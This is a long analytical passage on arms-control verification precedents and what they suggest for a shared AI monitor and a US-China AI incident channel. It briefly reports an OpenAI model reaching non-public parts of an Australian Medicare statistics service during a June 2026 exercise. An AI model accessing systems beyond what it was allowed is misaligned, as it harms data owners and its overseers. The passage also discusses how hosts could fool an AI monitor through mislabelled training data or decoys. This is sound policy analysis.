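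The longest-running disputes were about where the aircraft could go. The treaty keeps flights at least 10 kilometres from the border of any state outside it. From 2010 Russia applied this rule along its borders with Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two regions of Georgia that it, unlike most governments, recognises as independent. According to *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies* (Davis, 2021), Georgia then banned Russian flights from 2012, and in 2018 the dispute kept the members from agreeing on how many flights each could make. Because the treaty's commission decides by consensus, no regular flights took place anywhere that year.

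In 2014 Russia limited flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory between Poland and Lithuania, to a total of 500 kilometres, saying that a Polish flight that year had endangered civil aviation. The United States responded in 2017 by limiting the length of Russian flights over Hawaii and withdrawing overnight accommodation at two air bases. Russia then cut the number of airfields open to American aircraft. In 2019 Russia refused an American and Canadian flight over a large military exercise. It cited safety and said the Americans had turned down another time slot.

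These restrictions reduced observers' coverage only slightly. An analysis in Riddle, an online journal on Russian affairs, noted that 500 kilometres was only just short of what a crew needed to see all of Kaliningrad, and that panoramic cameras could see past the 10-kilometre strip from the right altitude. But each restriction set a precedent for one government to decide alone which parts of its territory to open.

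The United States announced in May 2020 that it would leave the Open Skies Treaty, and it left that November. Mike Pompeo, the secretary of state, cited the Russian restrictions and alleged that Moscow appeared to be using the images to help target critical infrastructure with precision weapons. When reporters asked for details, an assistant secretary said he was not at liberty to give them, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Withdraw from Open Skies Treaty*. William Evanina, then head of American counterintelligence, accused Russia of using the flights to collect intelligence on civilian infrastructure, in a statement carried by Intelligence Community News' *ODNI leaders comment on Open Skies treaty*.

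Better cameras had increased this worry. In September 2018 the United States refused to certify a new Russian aircraft with digital cameras, then relented within days. The Congressional Research Service (2020) reports that some officials feared the better optics would make up for weaknesses in Russia's satellites. Others replied that the cameras were within the treaty's limits, that anyone could buy them, and that commercial satellites took sharper pictures. The public evidence does not settle whether Russia gained much. Certifying the equipment did not let the United States control what Russian analysts did with the pictures.

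As conditions for staying, Russia asked the remaining members to promise in writing that they would not pass images of Russia to the United States and would allow flights over American bases in Europe. Sixteen European states rejected its deadline at the end of December 2020. In May 2021 the Biden administration told Moscow that it would not rejoin, and Russia left on 18 December 2021. Graef counts 32 states still in the treaty, none of which can now fly over Russia or the United States.

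Neither government accused the other of forging images when it explained why it left. The checks on cameras and film seem to have worked, but the disputes over flight routes and the use of the pictures went unresolved. A shared AI monitor could fail over similar disputes even if both sides were satisfied that nobody had tampered with it.

### American sensors in the Sinai passes

Egypt and Israel accepted ground sensors that belonged to neither of them. In September 1975, two years after their last war, they agreed to move their armies further apart in the Sinai Peninsula. Israel pulled back from the Mitla and Giddi passes, the main routes through the hills east of the Suez Canal. Each side feared that the other would rush tanks through the passes, so an American proposal attached to the agreement put the United States in charge of early warning there. The Sinai Field Mission, with at most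 200 American civilians, started work in February 1976.

Egypt and Israel each had a surveillance station near the passes, with up to 250 people, to look deep into the other's territory. The Americans ran smaller watch stations and planted unattended sensors around the ends of the passes. These included seismic sensors that detected footsteps and engines, microphones, infrared beams that registered anything that broke them, and buried cables that responded to the strain of something passing over them. When a sensor went off, an operator in a watch station looked to see what had caused it, and could tell a United Nations patrol from an army truck.

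The mission had to report immediately to Egypt, Israel and the UN force in the buffer zone if any armed force other than the UN's entered a pass or prepared to enter one. The Americans also checked everyone and everything that went in or out of the two national stations, so that neither side could secretly turn its station into a military base.

Each government therefore received more than raw readings, because an American had already judged what the sensor had detected. Both governments could tolerate this for several reasons. Almost nobody was allowed in the passes, so the operator seldom had to make a subtle judgement. Both governments needed American aid and diplomacy, and stood to lose a lot if Washington caught them cheating. Israel had little faith in UN troops, who had left Sinai in 1967 at Egypt's request, whereas the Americans had promised to leave on request only if both sides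 asked. Each side could also use its own station to check part of what the Americans reported.

In January 1980 Israel withdrew much further east under its peace treaty with Egypt, and the Americans stopped watching the passes. The mission then checked compliance with the agreed limits on forces until a new multinational force took over in April 1982. No army tried to take the passes by force in those years, so nobody knows how the two governments would have responded if the Americans had warned of an invasion and one government had denied it.

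The third party is the hardest part of this arrangement to copy. The United States could fill that role between Egypt and Israel because it was far stronger than either and both wanted its goodwill. No country has that kind of influence over both the United States and Russia, or over both the United States and China. A neutral organisation could run the equipment, as the CTBTO does, but it would have much less power to punish a government that interfered.

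### Showing weapons to satellites

The great powers have mostly watched each other by satellite, without an intermediary. President Johnson told the Soviet leadership in the 1960s that the United States would place "maximum reliance" on national technical means. The Arms Control Association thinks this assurance probably helped bring Moscow into talks on limiting nuclear weapons. The agreements that followed barred each side from interfering with the other's satellites. The US Senate never ratified the second of them, SALT II, but both countries observed it until 1986 without on-site inspections.

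Later treaties added inspectors. New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025, Putin had offered to keep to its numerical limits for another year. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (2026) calls this a sharp change from 2023, when Russia argued that arms control could not be separated from the war in Ukraine. Russia presented the offer as needing only an American statement, not negotiations, so each country would have had to verify the other's numbers with its own satellites.

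In November 2025, three months before New START expired, the Princeton physicist Morić and Korda of the Federation of American Scientists proposed a way to monitor weapons without inspectors. They call it "cooperative technical means". Each state would still use its own satellites or buy commercial images, but the other would help by bringing weapons into view at agreed times. There is a modest precedent in New START, under which a country proved it had scrapped a bomber by cutting up the fuselage and leaving it in the open for at least 60 days.

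The inspecting state would choose a missile silo and a time, and the host would open the silo door as a satellite passed. The host would open the hatches of submarines in port in the same way. The best ordinary commercial images have a resolution of about 30 centimetres, which may not be sharp enough to show whether a missile is inside. In one such picture of a submarine, Morić and Korda could not tell whether the bumps in the open tubes were missile canisters or protective seals. Government satellites can take sharper images. In 2019 President Trump published a classified photograph of an Iranian launch site, and outside analysts worked out that the satellite could resolve 10 centimetres or less.

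A host might also load an empty silo while no satellite was overhead. A study from 2000 estimated that loading one large Russian missile took about 12 hours, and the work needs cranes and heavy vehicles. Satellites that pass more often than every 12 hours should therefore record at least part of the loading. Radar satellites help because they can take images at night and through cloud.

Re-entry vehicles, the cones that carry warheads down to their targets, are harder to check. New START inspectors visited a missile and counted the bumps under a cover. If the host said an object was not nuclear, the inspectors could test it with a radiation detector. Under the proposal, the host would remove the missile's nose section at a time the inspecting state chose and uncover the cones for a passing satellite to count.

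Choosing missiles at random makes satellite checks useful even though most missiles would go unchecked. Suppose a country has 400 missiles and secretly adds warheads to 40 of them. If its rival picks ten at random each year, the chance of picking at least one overloaded missile is about 66 per cent. With 30 picks, it rises to 96 per cent. The calculation assumes that the country cannot remove the extra warheads after learning which missile its rival has picked and before the satellite arrives. Morić and Korda expect states to accept more satellite checks than visits, because satellite checks disturb a base less.

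### What the AI would count

Morić and Korda give AI its clearest role in monitoring bombers. Radar satellites would monitor air bases in all weather, and an algorithm would detect the aircraft, sort them by type and count the nuclear bombers. When the sky cleared, the system would direct a sharper optical satellite to photograph the identifying codes painted on the aircraft. Remote inspectors would compare the codes with the host's declarations to check that each bomber was where it should be.

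An algorithm working alone would have to be extremely accurate. If it identified each of 50 parked aircraft correctly 98 per cent of the time, and its errors were independent, it would identify all 50 correctly only about 36 per cent of the time. The painted codes allow it to be less accurate, because a person can read them in the photograph and settle disputes. A host could still cheat by painting one code on two aircraft and showing them on different days, but inspectors could catch this by photographing several bases at nearly the same time.

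AI could also watch warhead stores. Radar satellites measure the phase of the returning signal, which depends on the distance to the ground, so comparing two scans can reveal tracks or tiny movements of the surface that a photograph would not show. An algorithm could search these comparisons and alert inspectors to unusual activity. Hosts could make this easier by covering access roads with compacted sand or laying chains across them, which a truck would disturb but the wind would not. They could also put simple motion sensors on the gates, as the Americans did at the ends of the Sinai passes.

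Such an alert reveals much less than a bomber count. The truck might have carried warheads or food for the guards. The inspecting state would have to ask which, and Morić and Korda want a joint commission where it could. They expect inspectors to build a case from inconsistencies over months or years, not from one suspicious delivery. This slow approach suits a treaty limiting arsenals, but it would help little in a crisis, when each government would want to know that same day why trucks were leaving a warhead store.

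A satellite cannot tell a nuclear re-entry vehicle from a decoy, so its count gives only an upper limit on the number of warheads. Morić and Korda reply that a host has little reason to pass off decoys as warheads, except when it is pretending to dismantle weapons. Inflatable dummies or covers inside a silo could also make a loaded launcher look empty or an empty one look loaded. Morić and Korda's remedies include lighting the inside of the silo, painting missiles in distinctive colours and putting radar reflectors in empty silos. These measures make deception harder, but all depend on the host's help. A few warheads moved one at a time would probably escape notice. Morić and Korda accept this because they think cheating on a scale that mattered would need more vehicles, buildings and guards than a country could hide.

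They also note that in January 2025, almost two years after Russia's suspension, the US government still had high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the treaty's limits. This supports their view that satellites can detect a large build-up. But American analysts were working from years of earlier inspections and declarations, and that knowledge becomes less useful as forces change.

### Training data, explanations and secrets

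The algorithm would need examples to learn from. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, already uses AI on satellite images. *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification*, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, lists difficulties that include the need for large, unbiased datasets and the risk of manipulated images. Al-Sayed, a fellow at the Union of Concerned Scientists, is studying how biased training data might distort the way AI interprets images of strategic weapons.

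The shortage of data is worse for some targets than for others. Satellites have photographed bombers parked in the open for decades, but pictures of open silos are much rarer, and pictures of silos with a convincing dummy inside are rarer still. *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy* (2026) proposes a related tool for checking the size of very small nuclear tests and describes a similar difficulty, since real test data is not expected to be readily available for training.

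Morić and Korda say little about training, but their scheme would produce new examples every time a host opened a silo. But the host would also supply the labels. If it declared that a silo holding a disguised missile was empty, and the inspecting state added the picture to its training set, the algorithm would learn to overlook that disguise. It would be safer to train mainly on silos whose contents the inspecting state knew without relying on the host, such as its own silos.

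The other difficulty is explaining the algorithm's conclusions. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors had to tell the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked identical from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* recounts that the inspectors used a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. Both sides understood how the detector produced its count, but they would not understand how a neural network classified a blur as a bomber.

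Morić and Korda do not answer this directly, but they favour commercial images partly because a government can show them to its rival, or to the public, without exposing its spy satellites. If A's algorithm counts 62 bombers where B declared 60, A can send B the picture and circle the two extra aircraft. B does not need to know how the algorithm found them. This works for objects that people can recognise, but less well when the only evidence comes from a classified satellite.

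Their fullest reply is to the worry that the other side would gain intelligence. They argue that a sensor hundreds of kilometres up cannot reveal the construction or composition of a re-entry vehicle, that hosts can cover parts of a launcher that are irrelevant to the treaty, and that viewing times can be short and secret. They also point out that American laboratories have published clearer photographs of their own re-entry vehicles than a satellite could take. Their further claim that no one could work out dimensions from satellite images goes a little too far. An American re-entry vehicle is roughly half a metre across at its base, so it would span about five pixels in an image with 10-centimetre pixels. That is enough to estimate its rough size, though for the United States that size is hardly a secret.

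Mobile missiles raise a more serious worry, since they survive by being hard to find. Morić and Korda would let hosts hide or remove the markings whenever launchers left on patrol. That protects the launchers in the field, but an algorithm trained on years of images of them at their bases might become better at finding them elsewhere. Morić and Korda's limits on what a camera can see do not address this risk, which resembles the American complaint that Russia was using pictures permitted under Open Skies for forbidden purposes. Treaty scholars also study the wider question of whether transparency makes spying easier.

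There is no public sign that Washington or Moscow took up the proposal in 2026. Morić and Korda suggest that the scheme could start informally, with one country opening a few silos and inviting the other to look.

### Whose judgement the rivals accepted

In both Open Skies and the proposed satellite scheme, each government interprets the pictures for itself, as it does with the test-ban network's recordings. Rivals have shown that they can agree on a camera and share its output for years, but this is little evidence of whether they would accept an AI system that interpreted the pictures for both of them.

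The Sinai mission is the better precedent for relying on an AI's interpretation, because Egypt and Israel did rely on somebody else's. But the Americans they relied on had to recognise soldiers and vehicles in places where hardly any should have been. An AI could probably do that today with cameras and the same kinds of ground sensor. To judge whether a column of trucks was an exercise or the start of an invasion, it would have to infer intentions, which the sensor operators in Sinai were never asked to do. A government also couldn't punish an AI for lying or put pressure on it by threatening to cut off aid.

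Two governments that held the same images and the same AI model could each repeat the analysis and confirm that they got the same answer, whereas Egypt could not repeat an American operator's glance through binoculars. But if the model had learned to overlook a disguised missile, both governments would get the same wrong answer. The AI would therefore be easiest to accept if it pointed to a place in an image that both governments already held and left their own analysts to decide what was there.

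## Missile-warning centres, hotlines and the US-China AI incident channel

Officers have only minutes to resolve a disagreement about a missile launch, far less than the weeks analysts can spend arguing about a photograph. The United States and Russia have shared live missile warnings in one room only once, in Colorado, for a few weeks around New Year 2000. They then agreed to open a permanent centre in Moscow but never built it. Otherwise, rivals that needed to communicate quickly have relied on hotlines, which carry messages between governments. The AI incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up in September 2026 is another such line. The two governments would not share a monitoring system, and each would learn only what the other chose to report.

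### Two false alarms

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning satellite signalled that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty in a control bunker south of Moscow, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He later explained that he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, and that he did not much trust the satellites, which had entered service only the year before. Soviet ground radars, which can detect a missile only once it rises above the horizon, also showed no sign of an attack. Investigators concluded that sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the alarm. It came at an especially dangerous time, three weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board.

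On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a research rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. Russian radar crews saw a large rocket with several stages, which at first resembled a missile from an American submarine. A single missile exploding high above Russia might have blinded the country's radars before a larger attack. The alarm reached President Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Within minutes the crews could tell that the rocket was heading away from Russia. Norway had notified Moscow of the launch weeks earlier, but nobody had passed the notice to the radar crews. Specialists still disagree about how dangerous the episode was.

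American warning data would have been more useful to Russia in 1995 than in 1983. The 1995 rocket was Norwegian, so Washington had no motive to lie about it, and American satellites could have confirmed a single launch from a known research site. In 1983, a Soviet officer who feared an American attack would have been asking the Americans whether they were attacking. Petrov could check the satellite warning against radars his own side had built, which was much more useful to him.

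### Russian officers in Colorado

In the late 1990s many computers stored the year as two digits, and engineers worried that some would fail when 1999 became 2000. If missile-warning computers failed, officers might see blank screens or false reports of missiles. Russia's warning network already had too few working satellites to watch the American missile fields around the clock, and it had lost an important radar station in newly independent Latvia.

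In spring 1999, Russia stopped cooperating with the United States on the Year 2000 computer problem in protest at NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, and it resumed only months before the deadline. In September, the two countries' defence ministers signed an agreement to watch for problems together. The Center for Year 2000 Strategic Stability opened in late December at Peterson Air Force Base in Colorado Springs. About 20 Russian officers took turns sitting beside American officers and watching the same screens. The Russians had direct lines to their commanders in Moscow.

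The centre received launch reports that the American warning system had already produced from its sensors' signals. It had its own building, some distance from the underground command post in Cheyenne Mountain where American officers did the actual warning work. The Russians could therefore see the reports without seeing how the system produced them.

Around New Year the American system detected three short-range missiles that Russia had fired at Chechnya. Russian commanders already knew about the launches, so for once the visiting Russians could check an American report against what their own military knew. They also learned something about how well American satellites could detect small missiles, although the United States had already revealed much of this during the 1991 Gulf War. A date error disabled an American ground station for several hours that night, but the station processed spy-satellite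 data that the centre never displayed.

The centre closed in mid-January without facing a false alarm or a crisis. It had about the easiest conditions a shared warning centre could have, since both governments feared the same fault in the same week and neither suspected the other of causing it. The episode still establishes that an American command could show Russian officers live warning data within a few months of agreeing to do so, while hiding its most sensitive methods.

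### The centre that nobody built in Moscow

Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin had announced a more ambitious plan in September 1998, and Clinton and Putin signed the agreement for a Joint Data Exchange Center on 4 June 2000. According to FAS's *Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC)*, both sides would have supplied warning-system data on ballistic missile and space rocket launches, and the centre would also have stored advance launch notices. The governments planned to add other countries' launches by the end of a third phase.

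| | Center for Year 2000 Strategic Stability | Joint Data Exchange Center |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Colorado Springs | Moscow |
| Fate | Ran for a few weeks around New Year 2000 | The governments signed in June 2000 and never built it |
| Whose warning data | American only | American and Russian |
| What officers would see | Launches that the American system had detected | Launches that either system had detected, and advance notices |

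For each launch, the two sides would have reported details such as the time, the general class of missile, the launch area, the direction, and roughly where and when the missile would land. Each side would have worked out these details before sending them to Moscow. Withholding the raw infrared readings would have protected the sensors, because those readings would have helped the other side work out how faint a flame a satellite could detect and how quickly it reacted.

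Filtering also made the data harder to believe. Seismologists can reanalyse recordings from the test-ban network, but a Russian officer who doubted an American report could not have reanalysed the signal behind it. In that respect the exchange would have resembled the 1984 seismic trial.

Filtering would not have stopped every leak either. If an American submarine had test-fired a missile in the Pacific and only the American report had appeared on the screen, everyone in the room would have learned of a gap in Russia's coverage. Russia could have hidden the gap by copying the American report, but then the second report would have added no evidence. The side with the weaker network has more to lose from such comparisons, and in 2000 that side was Russia.

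Some critics thought that shared data was the wrong remedy. Geoffrey Forden, a physicist then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2001 for helping Russia repair its own satellite warning system, because Russian commanders would be more likely to believe their own satellites in a crisis with the United States. However, such help strengthens a rival's military much more than exchanging data does.

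The disputes that held up the centre were mostly about liability, tax and funding. Washington wanted its contractors protected from Russian lawsuits if something went wrong, and the equipment it brought in exempted from Russian tax. Russian officials resisted both demands, and the same disagreements delayed American-funded work on dismantling weapons in Russia. The governments also argued over who should pay for what, although the sums were tiny compared with either country's military budget.

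Disputes over missile defence then strained relations between the two countries. In 2002 the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited missile defences, and it later planned to put interceptors in Poland. In 2007 Putin proposed an alternative to those plans that included reviving the Moscow centre and adding one in Brussels. Presidents Obama and Medvedev promised in 2009 to resume work on the Moscow centre, but after Russia seized Crimea in 2014 there was little prospect of reviving it.

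No public account attributes the delay to forged data or a rigged sensor, because the project never got far enough for anyone to tamper with it. A jointly operated AI monitor would also need a building, contractors, customs clearance and a budget, and either government could stall it over any of these without objecting to the AI.

### What a second alarm is worth

The value of sharing warnings depends on whether the systems make their mistakes separately. An invented example shows how much. Suppose the chance of an attack is one in a million on any day, and each warning system has a one-in-a-thousand chance of raising a false alarm on any day. Assume also that no system ever misses an attack. If *a* is the daily chance of an attack and *f* the daily chance of a false warning, then when a warning arrives:

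P(attack | warning) ≈ a ÷ (a + f)

The result is easier to see by counting over a million days, or about 2,700 years, in which one real attack would be expected.

| Warning | False warnings in a million days | Chance that the warning is real |
|---|---|---|
| One system raises an alarm | 1,000 | About 0.1 per cent |
| Two fully independent systems raise an alarm on the same day | 1 | About 50 per cent |
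| Two systems that share a tenth of their false alarms both raise one | About 101 | About 1 per cent |
| Two systems that share all their false alarms both raise one | 1,000 | About 0.1 per cent |

If the two systems are independent, a second alarm makes an attack about 500 times more likely than it was after the first. If a tenth of each system's false alarms come from a cause that triggers both, the second alarm makes an attack only about ten times more likely. In a million days, the two systems would then produce about 100 double false alarms from a shared cause and one by coincidence, so almost every double alarm would come from a shared cause.

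A second system that detects nothing is just as valuable for calming a crisis. The example assumes that neither system misses an attack, so if the second detects nothing, the first one's alarm must be false. Independent systems would expose 999 of every 1,000 false alarms this way. Systems that share a tenth of their errors would expose about 899, and systems that share all of them would expose none. The Soviet radars helped Petrov because the clouds and sunlight that cause false alarms in an infrared satellite do not affect radar.

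Suppose that A and B adopt the same AI model to interpret their warning data. If they feed it the same readings, as in the bottom row of the table, a missile report from A's computer and another from B's amount to only one piece of evidence. Using separate sensors helps, because a fault in A's satellite will not appear in B's data. But any pattern that the model has learned to misread, such as an unusual reflection from cloud, can still cause the same error in both countries at once. Training two models separately on the same recordings removes only part of this risk, since both could learn the same error from a mislabelled example.

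Agreement between the two computers would also look reassuring, and people who already trust machines too readily may treat the second answer as independent confirmation even if the models are too similar to provide it. A government that wants a second opinion should want the other side's model to differ from its own, preferably with different sensors and training examples.

The software that merges the data can also raise a false alarm by itself. In November 1979, computers at the joint American and Canadian air-defence command displayed a large Soviet attack because a training program had got into the live system. Officers resolved the alarm by directly contacting the radar and satellite stations, which had detected no attack. This check would have failed if the stations' operators had been reading their screens from the same computer.

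It is hard to measure what share of the two systems' errors have a common cause. At the hypothetical rate, each system raises a false alarm about once in three years, so two would produce about seven in a decade. That is too few to show whether a tenth have a common cause. Engineers would have to replay old recordings and near misses through both systems, but these tests would probably miss the rare event that would fool both.

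The chance that an alarm is real also depends on political tension. If a crisis raises the chance of an attack to one in a thousand per day, a single alarm from the same equipment means about a 50 per cent chance of attack. Two alarms from systems that share a tenth of their errors mean about 91 per cent. Most of the increase comes from what leaders feared before the alarm. Any truthful message that lowers that fear beforehand would therefore help as much as a better sensor.

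### Hotlines, risk reduction centres and calls that nobody answered

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to deliver and decode. Khrushchev announced his final decision over Radio Moscow to save time. The two governments agreed in June 1963 to install a direct teleprinter line, which began working that August. Each side wrote in its own language, which reduced the risk of a hurried mistranslation and gave the recipient a written text to consider.

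The hotline's equipment solved a small version of the problem that a shared monitor would face. Both sides used a commercial Norwegian cipher machine, which combined each message with a random key on a single-use paper tape, so neither had to reveal its own secret cipher machines or trust the other's. For much the same reason, the Open Skies negotiators later required cameras that any member could buy.

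In June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, and American aircraft flew towards it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow where the aircraft were going and why, which made their movements easier for the Soviets to interpret. The message was also easier to believe because Soviet ships in the Mediterranean could check whether the aircraft behaved as he had described.

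In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to add nuclear risk reduction centres, one at the State Department in Washington and the other at the defence ministry in Moscow. Officers there handle routine notices in standard formats at all hours, including missile-launch notifications, which continued after notifications under New START had stopped. The two sides exchanged more than 25,000 notices under New START alone. The standard formats leave little room for argument, and the daily traffic shows each side that the equipment works and the other centre is staffed.

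The centres also provide the nearest precedent for reporting AI incidents. In 2013 Washington and Moscow agreed to use them for serious cyber incidents. In October 2016 the Obama administration sent a warning through the link about interference in the American election. The message arrived, but the two governments never agreed on who had done what. A cyber intrusion has no launch site or flight path for both sides to see, and an intrusion by an AI agent would have none either.

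American officials have often been unable to reach their Chinese counterparts in a crisis. After an American surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan in April 2001, they could not get through for hours. The two defence ministries have had a telephone link since 2008, but in 2021 Kurt Campbell, then the senior White House official for Asia, complained that the hotlines rang for hours in an empty room. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a call and Beijing refused, saying that Washington had not created the right atmosphere for one.

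Western specialists give two main explanations for unanswered calls to China. Chinese officers may lack the authority to speak until the Communist Party's leaders have decided what to say. Chinese strategists have also argued that reliable crisis lines make it safer for American ships and aircraft to operate close to China, which Beijing would rather discourage. Better telephones would not fix either problem. An unanswered call is also a signal, as the silence of the Russian radiation stations was in 2019, and the caller has to guess whether it means the other side is confused, hostile or waiting for orders.

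The US and Chinese militaries agreed in September 2026 to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible, according to Xinhua. Officers met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) carried the American summary, which mentions additional channels and ways to communicate quickly but announces no new hotline.

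The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, has proposed CATALINK, a network for many countries that would replace hotlines between pairs of countries. Leaders would write short messages on a simple device whose design and code anyone could inspect. The messages would travel over many radio and satellite routes, so some would get through even if war or a cyberattack disabled ordinary communications. Each government could build its own copy of the device instead of accepting a rival's.

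No nuclear-armed state has announced that it will adopt CATALINK, and the system could not make a reluctant leader reply, or reply honestly. The device is the part of CATALINK relevant to a shared monitor. It only encrypts and sends a few words, so it is much easier to check than a warning sensor with an AI model inside, and it contains no military secrets. If rivals could not agree on how to inspect the device, they would have little hope of agreeing on how to inspect the sensor.

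### A channel for AI incidents

On 20 September 2026 Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed an alert system for AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that the talks left out controls on chip exports. The two countries had held one earlier government dialogue on AI, in Geneva in 2024, which produced little. This time they discussed AI within their trade negotiations, and China's commerce ministry described the talks as the first AI dialogue under that arrangement, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

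Trump and Xi agreed to the AI incident channel during Xi's state visit. Each government published its own wording, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| The talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

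The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the US and Chinese versions probably mean the same thing. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported the White House's statement that both leaders had agreed to use the new term. The Chinese text kept "AI". The difference might matter if an official wanted a reason not to report a fault in a fairly simple program, since such a fault is easier to leave out of a channel for "super intelligence" than out of one for AI.

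Neither text defines an incident. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, said the Chinese statement gave few details. By mid-November the public still did not know who would staff the channel, what would trigger a report or what the recipient should do next, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent had said only that either government should be able to notify the other swiftly of a serious incident involving its own models. He did not say whether a government could also use the channel to ask or complain about an incident it blames on the other's models.

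Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, gives the most detailed public list of what remained to settle in the November dialogue. It reports, citing people involved on the Chinese side, that time had been short in September and that the two governments meant to take up specifics in November. It recommends that they first agree on what counts as a major risk and which model behaviours count as a serious loss of control. They should then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens to a government that fails to report.

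Penalties would be the hardest item, because a government cannot punish a failure to report an incident unless it learns that the incident happened, and the channel gives it no way to find out. Under New START, by contrast, inspectors and satellites could catch a country whose actions did not match its notices.

The deadline also has a practical limit, because a government can pass on only what it knows. During a training and evaluation exercise in June 2026, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Information Age reported in November that the government of Australia, an American ally, did not learn of the breach until September. If the service had been Chinese, a hotline between Washington and Beijing would have carried no warning of the breach for three months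 unless OpenAI had told Washington sooner or Chinese engineers had noticed the intrusion themselves.

In that second case, a message would help more if it included information that an attacker would rarely give away. Suppose, with invented figures again, that Chinese officials find an American AI agent in a power company's network and think an accident and a deliberate attack equally likely. Washington tells them it was an accident. If it would say so after 90 per cent of accidents but also after 60 per cent of deliberate attacks, the message raises the chance that it was an accident only from 50 to 60 per cent. Now suppose the message also includes the agent's activity logs and enough detail for Chinese engineers to shut the agent out. If Washington would send all of this after 90 per cent of accidents but only 10 per cent of deliberate attacks, the chance that it was an accident rises to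 90 per cent.

Sharing such detailed logs might reveal what the model can do, which weakness it exploited and how its developer monitors it. A company would worry about its secrets, and its government might want to keep the weakness undisclosed so that its own spies could use it. Like the designers of a warhead inspection, the channel's designers therefore have to give the other side enough information to reassure it without revealing too much. Nobody has yet said publicly how they would do this.

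### What November produced

Before Trump and Xi met again, Bessent said that the US and China would use a dialogue in Shenzhen to share testing methods and create a direct line for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two leaders met there on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies.

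The main AI result that followed concerned military decisions instead. Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) gives a broader Chinese account, in which Xi called for more communication about AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control. That passage does not mention military operations.

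The Trump-Xi understanding extends a 2024 statement by Biden and Xi that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the new understanding would work. Neither side can see inside the other's command posts to check compliance. An officer who approved whatever the computer recommended would satisfy the rule just as Petrov would have, though Petrov judged his computer's warning to be false.

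On 24 November, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article about what the two countries should discuss next, still described the dialogue as due that month. As of early December, neither government appears to have published an account of a separate AI session, named the incident channel's operators, or announced that the line was open. They may have made progress in private. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

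Supporters' case for the channel does not depend on verification. Bessent presents the talks as a way to manage shared risks and avoid misunderstandings between two countries that will go on competing. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. Yuyuan Tantian adds that reports would build a record of cases that could help both sides learn how AI incidents develop. The seismologists' trials before the test-ban treaty offer some support for this idea.

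According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries lack shared criteria for when to give notice and a common understanding of how to respond. One of them could therefore still mistake a technical failure for an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, but warns that distrust could hold back even those. Beijing wants the United Nations to be the main forum rather than the bilateral talks, according to a foreign ministry spokesman in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

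LaRoche's doubt is more serious, because the incidents most worth reporting look like attacks. In the same interview in which he praised the military understanding, Bessent said "dangerous" Chinese AI models had played a part in cyberattacks. An official in Beijing who reported a runaway Chinese model would be supplying evidence for that accusation, and an American official would face the same problem in reverse. Trade disputes are another risk. The US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips in the week of the Shenzhen meeting, and either government could let the channel lapse in response to a similar measure later.

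The two governments could still make the line more dependable without agreeing on what counts as an AI incident. Operators of the 1963 hotline exchanged test messages every hour, often passages of literature. Hourly tests on the AI channel would reveal no secrets and would quickly show whether each side was answering, which has been a problem with past calls between Washington and Beijing.

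## Comparative studies: who is allowed to monitor whom

When two states sign an arms-control agreement, they nearly always check compliance themselves. International staffs like the one in Vienna are common only in agreements among many states. A jointly operated monitor would therefore require two rivals to rely on a checker that neither controls, which rivals have rarely done.

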